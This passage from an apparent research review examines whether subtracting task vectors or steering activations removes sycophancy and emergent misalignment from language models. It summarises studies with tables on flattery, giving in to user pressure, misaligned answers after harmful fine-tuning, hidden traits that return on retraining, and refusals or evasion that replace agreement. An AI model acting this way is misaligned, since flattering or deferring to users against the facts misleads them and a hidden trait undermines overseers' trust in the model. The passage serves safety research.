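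| DSTC9 (customer service) | Flan-T5 large | 6.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| DSTC11 (customer reviews) | Flan-T5 base | 76.6 | 60.0 | 41.1 |

The weighted method had a clearer advantage in human evaluation when Daheim and colleagues applied it to a model that already used special tokens to encourage faithful answers. On Wizard of Wikipedia, judges rated 85.5% of that model's answers as fully supported by the document, compared with 88.8% after plain subtraction and 96.8% after weighted subtraction.

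The Fisher-weighted models also copied more text word for word from documents than the unedited models did, on both Wizard of Wikipedia and DSTC9. Copying is an easy way to avoid unsupported claims. In the human evaluation, the Fisher-weighted model with the special tokens scored slightly lower for paraphrasing and for moving the conversation forward.

To counter this, Daheim and colleagues added a second task vector, from a model trained on answers that paraphrased their source. Compared with the unedited model, the combined edit raised the share of supported answers on Wizard of Wikipedia from 72.3% to 75.1% and the paraphrasing score from 1.19 to 1.25 on a scale of 1 to 2. On DSTC9, it raised the share of supported answers from 89.7% to 94.7%, but the paraphrasing score still fell from 1.71 to 1.49. Daheim and colleagues suspect that they chose the wrong training examples for DSTC9, because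 their measure of copying could not distinguish a paraphrase from an unrelated follow-up question.

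## Subtracting a trait after further training, or one learned another way

A developer who finds that a model is too sycophantic may have trained it several more times since it learned to be. The model may also have learned sycophancy from different data, or through a different training method, than those used in the fine-tune that supplied the task vector. In either case, the vector may not match the trait.

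### What later training does to a task vector

Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, analyzes subtracting a trait after further training. Let θ be the model's weights before it learned the trait, and let Δ be the task vector of the fine-tune that taught it. Let T be the later training, treated as a function from starting weights to final weights. T is deterministic if the data, data order and random seed are fixed.

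The finished model is T(θ + Δ). The developer would like to have T(θ), a model with the same later training that never learned the trait. Expanding around θ gives

T(θ + Δ) = T(θ) + JΔ + terms in Δ² and higher

The matrix J describes how a small change in the starting weights alters the final weights. To first order, the finished model therefore contains JΔ, not Δ. Subtracting λΔ leaves an error of

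(J − λI)Δ

where I is the identity matrix. This is zero only if JΔ = λΔ, which means that later training did nothing to Δ except rescale it.

Suppose a model has two weights, Δ is (1, 0), and later training turns it into (0.8, 0.3). Subtracting Δ at full strength leaves (−0.2, 0.3). The best choice is λ = 0.8, which leaves (0, 0.3), about 35% of the length of the transformed change. No value of λ can remove the 0.3, because Δ's second entry is 0.

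Ordinary training can easily rotate a vector in this way. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns a small displacement v into v − ηHv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The displacement does not change if the loss is flat along v, but if the loss curves enough that each step removes 1% of the displacement, only 13% is left after 200 steps. A task vector usually has parts of both kinds, so later training shrinks some parts much more than others and changes the vector's direction. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights by the same factor, would by itself only rescale Δ.

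### A second correction term

Sweeney's remedy is to estimate the part that plain subtraction misses, R = JΔ − Δ, and subtract that too:

edited weights = T(θ + Δ) − λΔ − γR

In the example, R is (−0.2, 0.3), and setting both λ and γ to 1 subtracts exactly (0.8, 0.3). For a real model, J is far too large to compute, so Sweeney estimates JΔ from two training runs:

JΔ ≈ [T(θ + Δ) − T(θ − Δ)] / 2

This is the odd part of the training procedure's response to Δ, so the terms in Δ² cancel. The first run is already done, because it produced the finished model. The second run subtracts the task vector from the original model, then repeats all the later training.

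That extra computation is hard to justify in practice. A developer who can repeat the later training from θ − Δ could use the same amount of compute to repeat it from θ and get T(θ) itself. Sweeney argues that editing the finished model preserves details of its history that a retrained model would not share, but the estimate already depends on replaying the later training with the same data, and T(θ) would come from the same replay. The correction is more useful for explaining what plain subtraction gets wrong.

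Sweeney tested it on memorized facts, not on a trait. Each small language model first learned 64 random codes paired with project names, then went through safety training that taught it to refuse questions about those projects. The aim was to remove the codes and keep the refusals. The table shows how much more of the refusal strength the corrected edit recovered than plain subtraction did, on a scale where 0 is the unedited model and 1 is T(θ):

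| Model | Gain, first 20 trials | Gain, new trials |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 0.35 |

The corrected edit beat plain subtraction in all 60 of the first trials on the three small models, and in all 70 of the new trials. Both edits hid the codes about equally well, leaving the models barely better than chance at telling a true code from decoys. Plain subtraction was therefore enough to suppress the codes, but it was worse at preserving what the later training had added. Gradient ascent did far worse, leaving refusals much weaker than in the unedited model.

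The experiment supports the theory less strongly than the win rate suggests. In theory, λ and γ should be equal and close to 1. When Sweeney kept them equal and searched the same number of candidates, the advantage over plain subtraction averaged about 0.12, a third of the full gain. In the first trials on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the search always chose a γ of 2 or −0.5, the two ends of its range. Sweeney attributes this to higher-order terms. But the search picked the edit with the strongest refusals among those that passed its other checks, so some of the gain may come from a free parameter that happened to strengthen refusals.

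### When the edit survives and the behavior returns

Later training can also weaken the effect of an edit while leaving the edit to the weights almost intact. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built a steering direction into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model. The steered behavior weakened, but the weights moved only 0.4% of the way back to their pre-edit values on average, and never more than 2%. Across 20 runs, how far the weights moved back did not correlate significantly with how far the behavior did.

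Fine-tuning changed the weights along the edited direction 2.9 times as much as along a random one, but the change was almost at right angles to the one that would have reversed the edit. This resembles the two-weight example, where most of the first entry remains and a new second entry appears.

If a developer subtracts a sycophancy vector, fine-tunes the model, and sees the sycophancy return, the full subtraction may still be in the weights. In that case, subtracting the same vector again would double the edit and its side effects, not restore a lost edit.

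Other edits may be less durable. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that later fine-tuning shifted the weight change made by the unlearning method NPO toward the opposite direction.

Directions in a model's internal states seem to last longer. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for several traits from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, and they still steered the finished assistant. The model may continue to represent a trait in much the same way while training changes the weights that produce it.

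### The same trait by another route

Two fine-tunes for the same trait can change the weights in almost unrelated ways. According to *Weight-space geometry*, a page in the record of the 134-adapter project, training the same trait twice from different random LoRA starting values gave weight changes with a cosine similarity of 0.018. This is largely because a rank-64 adapter responds to only about 2.5% of the directions in the model's internal state, and adapters with different starting values respond to mostly different directions. All 40 traits tested still matched their own second version best, so some trait signal remained.

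With a similarity that low, subtracting the best multiple of one vector removes about 0.03% of the other's squared length. The subtraction could still remove the trait. Suppose each fine-tune raises the log-odds of flattery by 2. If the effects are linear, subtracting the second vector from a model that learned flattery through the first returns the log-odds to their original value. However, the weights end up about 1.4 times as far from the original model as they were before the subtraction. The model keeps the side effects of the first fine-tune and gains the reverse of the second's.

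In practice such cancellation may be unreliable, since subtracting three separately trained vectors for the same robot skill gave very different results.

The training method can matter too. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on several kinds of harmful data and measured how often the models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA training, but only 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. LoRA moved the model's internal states toward a direction associated with misalignment, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it. A developer who used a LoRA run to save compute when estimating the effect of a full fine-tune could therefore get a vector for a trait the full fine-tune never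 produced.

Models trained on different data can also represent what looks like the same trait differently. For each kind of harmful data, Drake and Eberstadt computed a direction, the difference between the model's average internal states on misaligned and aligned answers. Repeated training on insecure code gave directions with cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. The similarity was only 0.18 to 0.30 between insecure code and bad medical advice, and 0.12 or less for every other pair of datasets.

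They then removed these directions from a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned misalignment from bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction in a band of layers roughly halved the misaligned answers, from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction had no such effect. Removing the direction from insecure code did not eliminate the misalignment, even though most people would describe the models trained on the two datasets in the same words.

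These results concern activation directions, not task vectors. They give good reason to doubt that a vector learned from one dataset will match a trait learned from another, but they do not measure how well subtracting a task vector works.

Translating an activation direction into a weight edit is also difficult. Nadaf took three published adapters that make Qwen2.5-14B misaligned and subtracted only the part of each weight change that wrote along his persona directions, but misalignment did not fall. That part made up 0.3% of the weight change, so removing it did about as much as removing a random part of the same size. In another edit, he cleared the directions from the weights that write to the model's internal state. When he extracted the main directions again from the edited model, about 97% of what he found lay in the space he had cleared. All of these edits used the same method of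 translating directions into weights, so a better one might work.

### Moving a vector to another fine-tune

A vector transfers much better between models that share a base model. Sun and colleagues added their personality vectors to other models built from the same Llama base, including one trained to play historical characters. Playing Beethoven, that model originally scored 2.4 out of 5 for extraversion and described itself as shy. With the high-extraversion vector added, it scored 3.9 and denied being shy.

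They also tried vectors trained on English dialogue in Korean and Chinese versions of Llama. These are the extraversion scores, with the original English model for comparison:

| Model | No vector | High vector added | Low vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama (α = 1) | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 |
| Korean | 3.15 | 4.44 | 3.00 |
| Chinese | 2.25 | 3.75 | 2.13 |

The high vector transferred well. The low vector lowered the score by less than 0.2 points in both languages, compared with 0.85 in the original model. In the Korean test, the effect was weaker than in the original model even though the personality vector had a larger coefficient, 1.4.

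Sun and colleagues also scaled down the change from the Korean fine-tune to 0.6 of its full strength. This moves the model back toward the original Llama, which was less extraverted, and might account for much of the small drop. Because they applied the trait vector to this weakened Korean model, a developer who wants to keep everything a later fine-tune taught would have to test whether the vector still works with that fine-tune at full strength.

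The researchers also added the vectors to a version of Llama that can interpret images. Ten people compared how the resulting models reacted to photographs liked by people who scored high on a trait. They usually judged that the model with the vector for a high level of that trait reacted more favorably.

These tests only added vectors. Subtraction could be harder to transfer, especially to the role-playing model, because subtracting a vector weakened the original Llama's ability to play a human character.

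Moving a task vector to a model with different pre-training is riskier, because a change that helped the first model may harm the second. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) filters the vector using the second model's gradient. It keeps an entry only if moving that weight in the proposed direction would lower the second model's loss on the task, and sets the rest to zero. Adding a small enough multiple of the filtered vector must then reduce the loss. By the same reasoning, subtracting a small enough multiple must increase it, which is the goal when removing a trait. The filter needs some examples of the trait, and the guarantee covers only small steps.

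### Pushing against a trait during training

Steering a model away from a trait during training can strengthen the trait, though a developer might try it to prevent a trait that is hard to remove afterwards. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while subtracting a misalignment direction from its internal states. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%, averaged over three training runs. Subtracting random directions of the same size left the rate between 15.5% and 19.4%.

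They think that training compensated for the steering. Suppose an internal state with a value of 3 along the misalignment direction best fits the data, and steering subtracts 2. Training must then raise the model's own contribution to 5, which remains when the steering stops.

By the same reasoning, steering toward the trait during training should help, because the model then has less to learn. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this by adding an "evil" direction to a model of the same size while it trained on harmful data. On a different set of bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 19.8% to 0.2%. But in reinforcement learning, a model rewarded for correct math answers reached only 38% accuracy with the direction added at the same strength, compared with 91% without it.

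Unlike subtracting a fixed amount of a direction, removing it completely sets the value along it to zero whatever the weights produce, so producing more of it does not help to fit the data. When Nadaf removed his persona directions from the internal states throughout training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained on, so the method may have blocked much more than the general trait. Drake and Eberstadt got a smaller but more selective effect with insecure code. Misalignment in coherent prose answers was 2.0% after training with the direction removed, compared with 5.1% with a random direction removed, and the model still learned to write insecure code.

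Nadaf found that preventing the weight updates from writing along the same persona directions had almost no effect. With the restriction, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without it.

### Sycophancy without its weight direction

The 134-adapter project began with a similar attempt on sycophancy. In *The drift experiment*, an earlier model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with LoRA on 600 school math problems whose solutions were correct but full of flattery. A judge then scored its sycophancy from 0 to 10 on 150 prompts that had nothing to do with math. The project repeated the training while forbidding the weight change to have any component along a sycophancy direction, and tried several other restrictions:

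| Training | Sycophancy | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.81 | 92.5% |
| Solutions without flattery | 1.68 | 91.0% |
| Flattering solutions | 9.20 | 90.0% |
| Flattering, one sycophancy direction forbidden | 9.39 | 90.5% |
| Flattering, eight directions forbidden | 9.22 | 92.0% |
| Flattering, difference between the flattering and plain fine-tunes forbidden | 9.27 | 89.5% |
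| Flattering, with a penalty on changed outputs | 1.93 | 91.5% |

None of the restrictions on direction made any real difference, even though measurements confirmed that the forbidden component stayed close to zero. The only method in the table that worked was a KL penalty, which penalized differences between the model's output probabilities and the original model's throughout training, rather than restricting the weights directly.

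The failures make sense if many different weight changes can produce sycophancy. Forbidding one direction blocks only the part of the trait's gradient that lies along it, and training can still use the rest. In the unrestricted fine-tune, the sycophancy direction accounted for only about 8% of the squared length of the weight change, so most of the change lay in directions that the restriction would still allow.

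The restriction only kept the component along the sycophancy direction at zero during training, whereas negation makes it negative after training, when the model can no longer learn sycophancy another way. The experiment therefore did not test negation, but it does show that a model can be very sycophantic with no component along a direction that an earlier fine-tune used, so the absence of that component is not evidence that the trait is absent.

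The evidence is preliminary because the project ran each condition only once and nobody has reviewed the results. The flattering fine-tune also made the model somewhat less coherent, which may have affected the judge's scores. More seriously, the original model could already solve 92.5% of the math problems, so it had almost nothing useful to learn. The penalty may have blocked sycophancy in particular, or just kept the model from changing much at all.

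Kaczér and colleagues provide some evidence on that question, though for emergent misalignment instead of sycophancy. Their KL penalty reduced misaligned answers by about 90% on each of four harmful datasets. It also stopped the model from learning algebra problems in which the symbols for the four arithmetic operations had swapped meanings. Accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols was 30% to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning, but 1% or less with the penalty. On questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, accuracy was 45% with the penalty and 42% with ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty seems to block tasks that contradict the model's habits more than tasks that add knowledge.

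Mixing in a small amount of ordinary training data avoided that problem. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples of good answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did, and left out refusals. Adding 5% of such data cut misalignment by 94% on average, and the model learned the swapped symbols about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. It could still give the narrow bad advice in its training data, so the added examples mainly stopped the behavior from spreading to other subjects.

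## Sycophancy: reduced, replaced or removed

By the tests set out earlier, an edit has removed sycophancy if the model stops giving in to users on new kinds of prompts, gives a proper answer instead, and does not relearn the habit faster than a model that never had it. No one appears to have run all three tests on a weight edit for sycophancy. Published experiments cover parts of them, often with methods other than negation.

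### Wrongful apologies

In *Persona Cartography*, Baines and colleagues came closest to a direct test of scaled adapters. They measured how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct apologized after a user wrongly objected to its answer, with and without their personality adapters. The agreeableness amplifier changed the rate, but the neutral control adapter changed it almost as much.

Suppose the amplifier raises the log-odds of a wrongful apology by 1.0 and the control adapter raises them by 0.9. Only 0.1 of the amplifier's effect then comes from agreeableness. If the effects are linear, inverting the amplifier lowers the log-odds by 1.0, but most of that drop comes from reversing the training procedure's effect on the model's manners and could be mistaken for a reduction in sycophancy. Subtracting the difference between the two adapters would isolate the trait better, though in this example it would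 lower the log-odds by only 0.1.

The adapters were trained on personality in general, so any effect on apologies had to carry over to a new kind of prompt, which strengthens the result. But an apology is a weak sign of sycophancy, because a model can apologize and then repeat its correct answer, or abandon the answer without apologizing. The measure also covers only mistaken objections, so it would not detect a model that had stopped admitting its real mistakes.

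### One direction in one layer

Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, edits the weights without training a task vector first. The method uses singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into a sum of simple terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one direction, v, in the layer's input and produces output along one direction, u, with strength σ. Noël changes the strength of the dominant direction in a single feed-forward matrix. Weakening it acts like a negative coefficient, and strengthening it like a positive one.

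This worked in ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion weights. The more Noël weakened the direction, the less often the models chose the user's answer over the correct one. *Belief Without Justification*, a companion paper, reports reductions of 31 to 77 percentage points. Strengthening the direction raised sycophancy by 18 points on neutral inputs. The reductions and the increase come from different kinds of prompt, so they don't show whether the effect is symmetrical.

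The size of the drop matters because the models had to choose between fixed answers. If there were two options, a model so damaged that it guessed would still pick the user's answer half the time, so such damage could lower the rate by at most 50 points. A drop of 77 points therefore requires a real preference for the other answer, while a drop of 31 points could occur without one.

Noël limits the dose to |α| ≪ 1/SNR, where SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio computed from the layer's weights alone. With an SNR of 20, α must stay well below 0.05. If the ratio compares the dominant direction with the rest of the matrix, as its name suggests, the rule keeps the change small relative to everything else the layer does.

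"Well below" is not an exact stopping point, and a developer could not find one by tracking sycophancy alone. Sycophancy falls monotonically as the direction gets weaker, while aggressive weakening reduces capability nonlinearly. Moderate weakening can apparently avoid this loss, since Noël reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning together on Gemma-4-E2B-it.

The edit failed on the eleventh model, Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose weights had no single dominant direction for compliance. Other work also suggests that one direction is often not enough. In a 64-question experiment in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), an instruction made a model favor sycophantic answers. Replacing the model's internal state, as it read the answers, with its state under the opposite instruction removed 81% of the effect. Replacing only the part along one sycophancy direction removed 30%, while replacing everything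 else removed 49%. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that its two models had no direction that could reliably stop them from giving in to pushback.

Findings also differ on where to edit. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that steering worked best in a few attention heads that attend especially to a user's expressions of doubt. Noël's edits change a feed-forward matrix instead. Both could be right, because the attention-head work studied models that abandon a correct answer when challenged, while Noël studied deference to stated opinions. Sycophancy may also depend on several parts of the model in sequence, so that an edit to any of them could interrupt it. A successful edit therefore shows that the behavior depends on the edited part, but doesn't show that the trait is stored only there. The earlier experiment that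 forbade a sycophancy direction during training also suggests this.

### Steering in both directions

Researchers have mapped the response to activation steering in more detail. The standard method for sycophancy, contrastive activation addition (CAA), steers with the average difference between a model's internal states on sycophantic and honest answers. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, tested it at several strengths. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who traced sycophantic agreement to attention heads.) These are their results for Gemma-2-9B on math questions to which the user had suggested an answer:

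| Steering strength | Sycophantic | Honest | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| −180 | 18.6% | 45.7% | 35.7% |
| −80 | 41.4% | 35.7% | 22.9% |
| 0 | 57.1% | 24.3% | 18.6% |
| 80 | 57.1% | 24.3% | 18.6% |
| 120 | 82.9% | 15.7% | 1.4% |
| 180 | 18.6% | 45.7% | 35.7% |

Sycophancy rises with steering strength up to 120, then falls below its original level at 180. Steering toward sycophancy at 180 lowered the sycophancy score exactly as much as steering away from it at −180. The two rows match to the decimal, so one may have been copied by mistake. Either way, more than a third of the answers at −180 were neither sycophantic nor honest, which the sycophancy score alone doesn't show.

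Chen and colleagues propose multiplying parts of a model's internal state instead of adding a vector to it. From 200 pairs of prompts, they find the 100 or 150 directions along which the difference between sycophantic and honest states varies most. At one layer, they multiply the part of the state in those directions by β² and the rest by β. Setting β to 1 changes nothing, while larger values make the model less sycophantic and smaller values make it more sycophantic.

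Across three models and three datasets, the rank correlation between β and honesty averaged 0.92, compared with −0.12 for CAA. A rank correlation measures only whether the answers come in the right order, so this is evidence that the effect is monotonic, not that it is linear. The method also seems sensitive to its exponent, since changing it from 2 to 1.5 or 2.5 reduced the correlation to 0.32 or 0.14, respectively. Because 2 works so much better than the values tested on either side, its success may partly reflect the datasets used to test it.

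Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) show in *Playing Devil's Advocate* why such experiments need random vectors. They measured the log-odds of choosing an answer that matched the user's opinion on philosophy questions. CAA lowered this by 1.97 on Qwen 3 32B and by 0.88 on Gemma 2 27B, while random vectors at the same strength lowered it by an average of 1.10 on Qwen and 0.22 on Gemma. Subtracting those averages leaves reductions of 0.87 and 0.66, which narrows the gap between the models from 1.09 to 0.21.

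The random vectors probably had more effect on Qwen because it started out more sycophantic. It chose the user's answer 84% of the time, and a disturbance that makes a model's choices more random pulls such a high rate down toward 50%. The same effect makes negation look better than it is at reducing sycophancy in the most sycophantic models.

Kelkar and colleagues also steered with vectors for general roles. Steering toward a skeptic, a judge or a devil's advocate reduced sycophancy, but steering toward a peacekeeper, a pacifist or a collaborator did not reliably increase it. On Gemma, where there was room for an increase, those three vectors raised the log-odds by an average of only 0.03. Vectors for a scientist and a contrarian reduced sycophancy on both models, but the coefficient had to be positive on Gemma and negative on Qwen. The curves were not monotonic across the full range of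 coefficients.

Simple subtraction can also harm a model's other abilities. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) applies a constant subtraction to the internal states of three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. This removed 31% to 42% of the influence of a user's stated belief, but the models kept only 65% to 75% of their original performance on school math problems. A subtraction that acts on every token is the closest activation-steering equivalent of a negated adapter, but the comparison is loose because the adapter's effect varies with the input.

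### What takes the place of agreement

Chen and colleagues tried a version of their method that kept only the sycophancy-related part of the internal state. It reduced sycophancy by up to 35.8 percentage points on average, more than twice as much as the full method. But at the highest strength, both sycophantic and honest answers fell to nearly zero on several combinations of model and dataset.

When a model's text stays fluent, it can be harder to notice that one behavior has replaced another. Inoculation prompting fine-tunes a model on examples of an unwanted behavior, using prompts that explicitly ask for that behavior. The request is then left out when people use the model, in the hope that the model has connected the behavior with the request instead of adopting it as a general habit. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a test on sycophancy in which Gemma 2B learned to agree with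 users by training on greatest common divisor problems where the user's proposed solution was always right. Telling the model during training that the user was correct reduced how often it later confirmed wrong solutions, for most of the prompts tested.

That measure scores a refusal the same as a correction. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* uses a rebuilt version of the same task to examine what models do instead of agreeing. It tested 16 inoculation prompts, each in two positions and with four random seeds. Placing the prompt after the user's message reduced sycophantic agreement by 20.9 points on average, and by 55.3 points for the most effective prompt. Yet genuine corrections made up less than 0.6% of responses in every condition.

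Whenever agreement fell by 10 points or more, other failures replaced it. The model refused the task, gave no usable answer, avoided a clear position, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's false answer or reasoning. In some cases, the model may have failed to correct the user because its arithmetic was too weak to find the right divisor. An honest model could still say it was unsure, but a measure of agreement would not distinguish this from evasion.

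A small experiment on Qwen3-8B shows a different kind of replacement. An ordinary fine-tune on the same type of problem made the model agree with wrong users 52% of the time. Inoculation prompting during that fine-tune reduced the rate to 5.2%. Counterfactual reflection training, applied to the already sycophantic model, reduced it to 1.8%. This method interrupts a conversation, asks the model what matters in the situation, and trains it only on its answer. Both methods train the model on text, so neither is negation, which applies a task vector with a negative coefficient.

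The model repaired by reflection had a better sycophancy score than the inoculated model, but it disputed users' correct answers 54% of the time. The inoculated model did so 15% of the time and the untrained model 13%. If half of all users were right, the inoculated model would give the correct verdict about 90% of the time and the repaired model about 70%.

Converting these rates to log-odds separates two things that a sycophancy score mixes together:

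| Model | Log-odds of agreeing when the user is wrong | Log-odds of agreeing when the user is right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculated | −2.9 | +1.8 | 4.7 |
| Repaired by reflection | −4.0 | −0.2 | 3.8 |

The average of the two log-odds describes how agreeable a model is, and the difference describes how well its agreement tracks the facts. The repaired model was much less agreeable than the inoculated one and somewhat worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. An edit that only made a model more contrarian would lower both log-odds by the same amount, which would improve the model's sycophancy score without changing the difference. The experiment used one model, one random seed and one kind of arithmetic problem, so its percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the same calculation can be used for any edit.

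Negation can fail in the same ways, as the inverted extraversion amplifier showed. The response that replaces agreement will depend on which answers the model was already likely to give. A capable model will probably give the correct capital of Australia, while a weaker model may hedge on a harder question.

Kelkar and colleagues tested their steered Qwen model for contrarian answers with eight true claims and eight false ones. The skeptic vector, the judge vector and CAA each produced the correct fact in all 16 cases. This is encouraging, but eight correct responses to true claims are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31%. An automatic search for key phrases had initially credited the CAA model with only 9 correct responses out of 16, partly because it counted "As an AI" as a refusal. The apparent difference disappeared when an AI reviewer rescored the same text.

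A model can also stay accurate but become worse to talk to. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of longer conversations, scores sycophancy separately from failures to validate a user when validation is appropriate. Its experiments change system prompts rather than weights. A prompt that balanced avoiding sycophancy with validating users reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy from 64.4% to 24.9%, with validation failures at about 1%. A strictly factual prompt reduced sycophancy by another 17.5 points but raised validation failures to 41.8%. On GPT-6-Astra, the balanced prompt reduced sycophancy from 27.4% to 8.2%.

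The benchmark's creators tuned the balanced prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so its result is closer to a best case than a typical one. A well-written instruction is still a useful baseline for judging a negated adapter, because it takes less effort and leaves the weights unchanged. But instructions do not always help. In *THESIS-MoE*, telling the models to answer objectively increased the influence of the user's belief by 8% to 29%.

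Praise should also be measured separately. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement inside models. A negated adapter could therefore stop a model from calling users brilliant without making it more likely to correct them, and a judge giving one overall score might still record a large improvement.

### Users who bring evidence

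Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured unjustified and justified changes of answer separately. A model yields without support if it abandons a correct answer because the user objects without offering evidence. It updates rationally if it corrects a wrong answer after seeing a reference note that supports the right one.

They used direct preference optimization to train four models to keep correct answers under pressure. This table shows how the two behaviors changed in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points. The last column gives the results when the same evidence is presented as the user's own opinion.

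| Test questions | Unsupported yielding | Updating on a reference note | Updating on the user's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| Facts about obscure subjects (PopQA) | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Checking claims (EX-FEVER) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Math (AQuA) | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |

On EX-FEVER and AQuA, the model became less sycophantic largely by becoming harder to persuade of anything. On PopQA, it improved in both respects. Across all models and datasets, the training reduced unsupported yielding in 12 of 16 cases. Ma and colleagues count a trade-off in nine of those 12, including small losses such as the 3.0 points on TruthfulQA. The other four cases all came from Qwen3-8B, which rarely gave in before the training and did so more often afterward.

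Ma and colleagues attribute the trade-off to overlap in how the model processes user pressure and evidence. They computed one direction for the change in the model's internal state when a user applies pressure and another for the change when it sees evidence. On TruthfulQA, the cosine similarity between them was typically about 0.6. At that value, subtracting one unit along the pressure direction also subtracts 0.6 of a unit along the evidence direction. When they removed the overlap before steering, the number of settings that improved updating without increasing unsupported yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36.

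That similarity may overstate how much the two behaviors share. Ma and colleagues computed both directions by comparing the model's state after a follow-up message with its state when there was no follow-up. Both directions therefore include the effect of receiving a second message, regardless of its content. Using a neutral follow-up as the baseline, such as a request to repeat the answer, would remove that shared effect.

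Better training data also reduced the conflict. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 on examples of both resisting pressure and accepting evidence, its rate of yielding to pressure on EX-FEVER fell by 26.4 points and it became slightly better at updating on evidence. Some trade-offs remained on other datasets. A similar approach might work for negation, although nobody seems to have tried it. A developer could include conversations with justified updates in the training data for both the sycophancy adapter and a control adapter, then subtract only the difference between the two. If both adapters learned to accept good evidence equally well, the difference would contain little of that ability, so subtracting it would mostly preserve the ability.

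### How quickly sycophancy returns

Relearning tests, the best-known way to find a hidden trait, have hardly been used on sycophancy. The main result comes from one researcher's blog post, *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic*. The researcher fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 3,236 flattering replies, which raised its overall sycophancy score from 0.256 to 0.467. Preference training on pairs of honest and sycophantic replies brought the score back down to 0.268. The share of correct answers that the model abandoned when challenged rose from 26% to 60% after the fine-tuning and returned to 26% after the preference training.

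The researcher then trained the repaired model and the base model on the sycophantic data for 50 steps each, with identical settings. After only 5 steps, the repaired model's sycophancy gap, the measure used in this test, was 0.280, already higher than the base model's 0.255 after all 50 steps.

The large difference in speed suggests that preference training had mostly hidden the habit, but other explanations are possible. The retraining used the same data as the original sycophantic fine-tune, so the repaired model may have retained particular replies as well as a general tendency to flatter. Preference training had also used those replies as the rejected answers. Retraining both models on new sycophantic conversations would separate the trait from memorized replies. The repaired model also started out slightly more sycophantic on one component of the score, accepting users' wrong suggestions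 44.7% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the base model.

The post's evidence from inside the model is weaker. A probe trained to detect sycophancy in the flattering model still partly detected it in the repaired one, scoring 0.677 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But it scored 0.611 on the base model, which never had the flattering fine-tune.

There appears to be no published relearning test of a negated adapter for sycophancy or any other trait. The robot experiment described earlier tested a skill, and its comparison model lacked the other skills too. Results from preference training can't substitute for such a test, because preference training leaves the original sycophantic weight change in place and adds another. What remains after negation depends on the model being edited.

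Subtracting a task vector at full strength from the model that acquired it restores the original model, including its relearning speed. Linear theory roughly predicts that subtracting the vector from the original model instead should make it take longer to become sycophantic. In a linearized model, the gradients of the outputs are the same at every point in weight space, so the edited model has no hidden advantage in learning sycophancy, and it starts out less sycophantic. If a real network became sycophantic faster than the original after this edit, that would be evidence of an effect the linear model doesn't capture.

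Subtraction is most useful to a developer when the model learned sycophancy from other data, but that is also when it is most likely to hide the trait. It may cancel the behavior while leaving most of the original weight change in place. This resembles preference training, so it would not be surprising if the sycophancy returned quickly.

Prompts and steering can provide an easier first check. In the small Qwen3-8B experiment, a system prompt telling the model always to agree raised sycophancy from 11.9% to 97.4% in the inoculated model and from 0% to 37.4% in the repaired model. These figures are hard to interpret because an ordinary model may also follow such an instruction. Steering gave a better comparison. Adding a sycophancy direction at one layer raised the inoculated model's rate from 0% to 46%, while the untrained model's stayed near 1%, so some effect of the sycophantic training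 evidently remained despite inoculation. The repaired model reached only 4%, but its general tendency to disagree may partly explain that.

### A protocol for a negated sycophancy adapter

For a conclusive test, researchers need to make a model sycophantic themselves so that they can compare it with the original. The following steps would test how sycophancy changes as the fine-tune is scaled and whether subtracting the fine-tune removes the trait.

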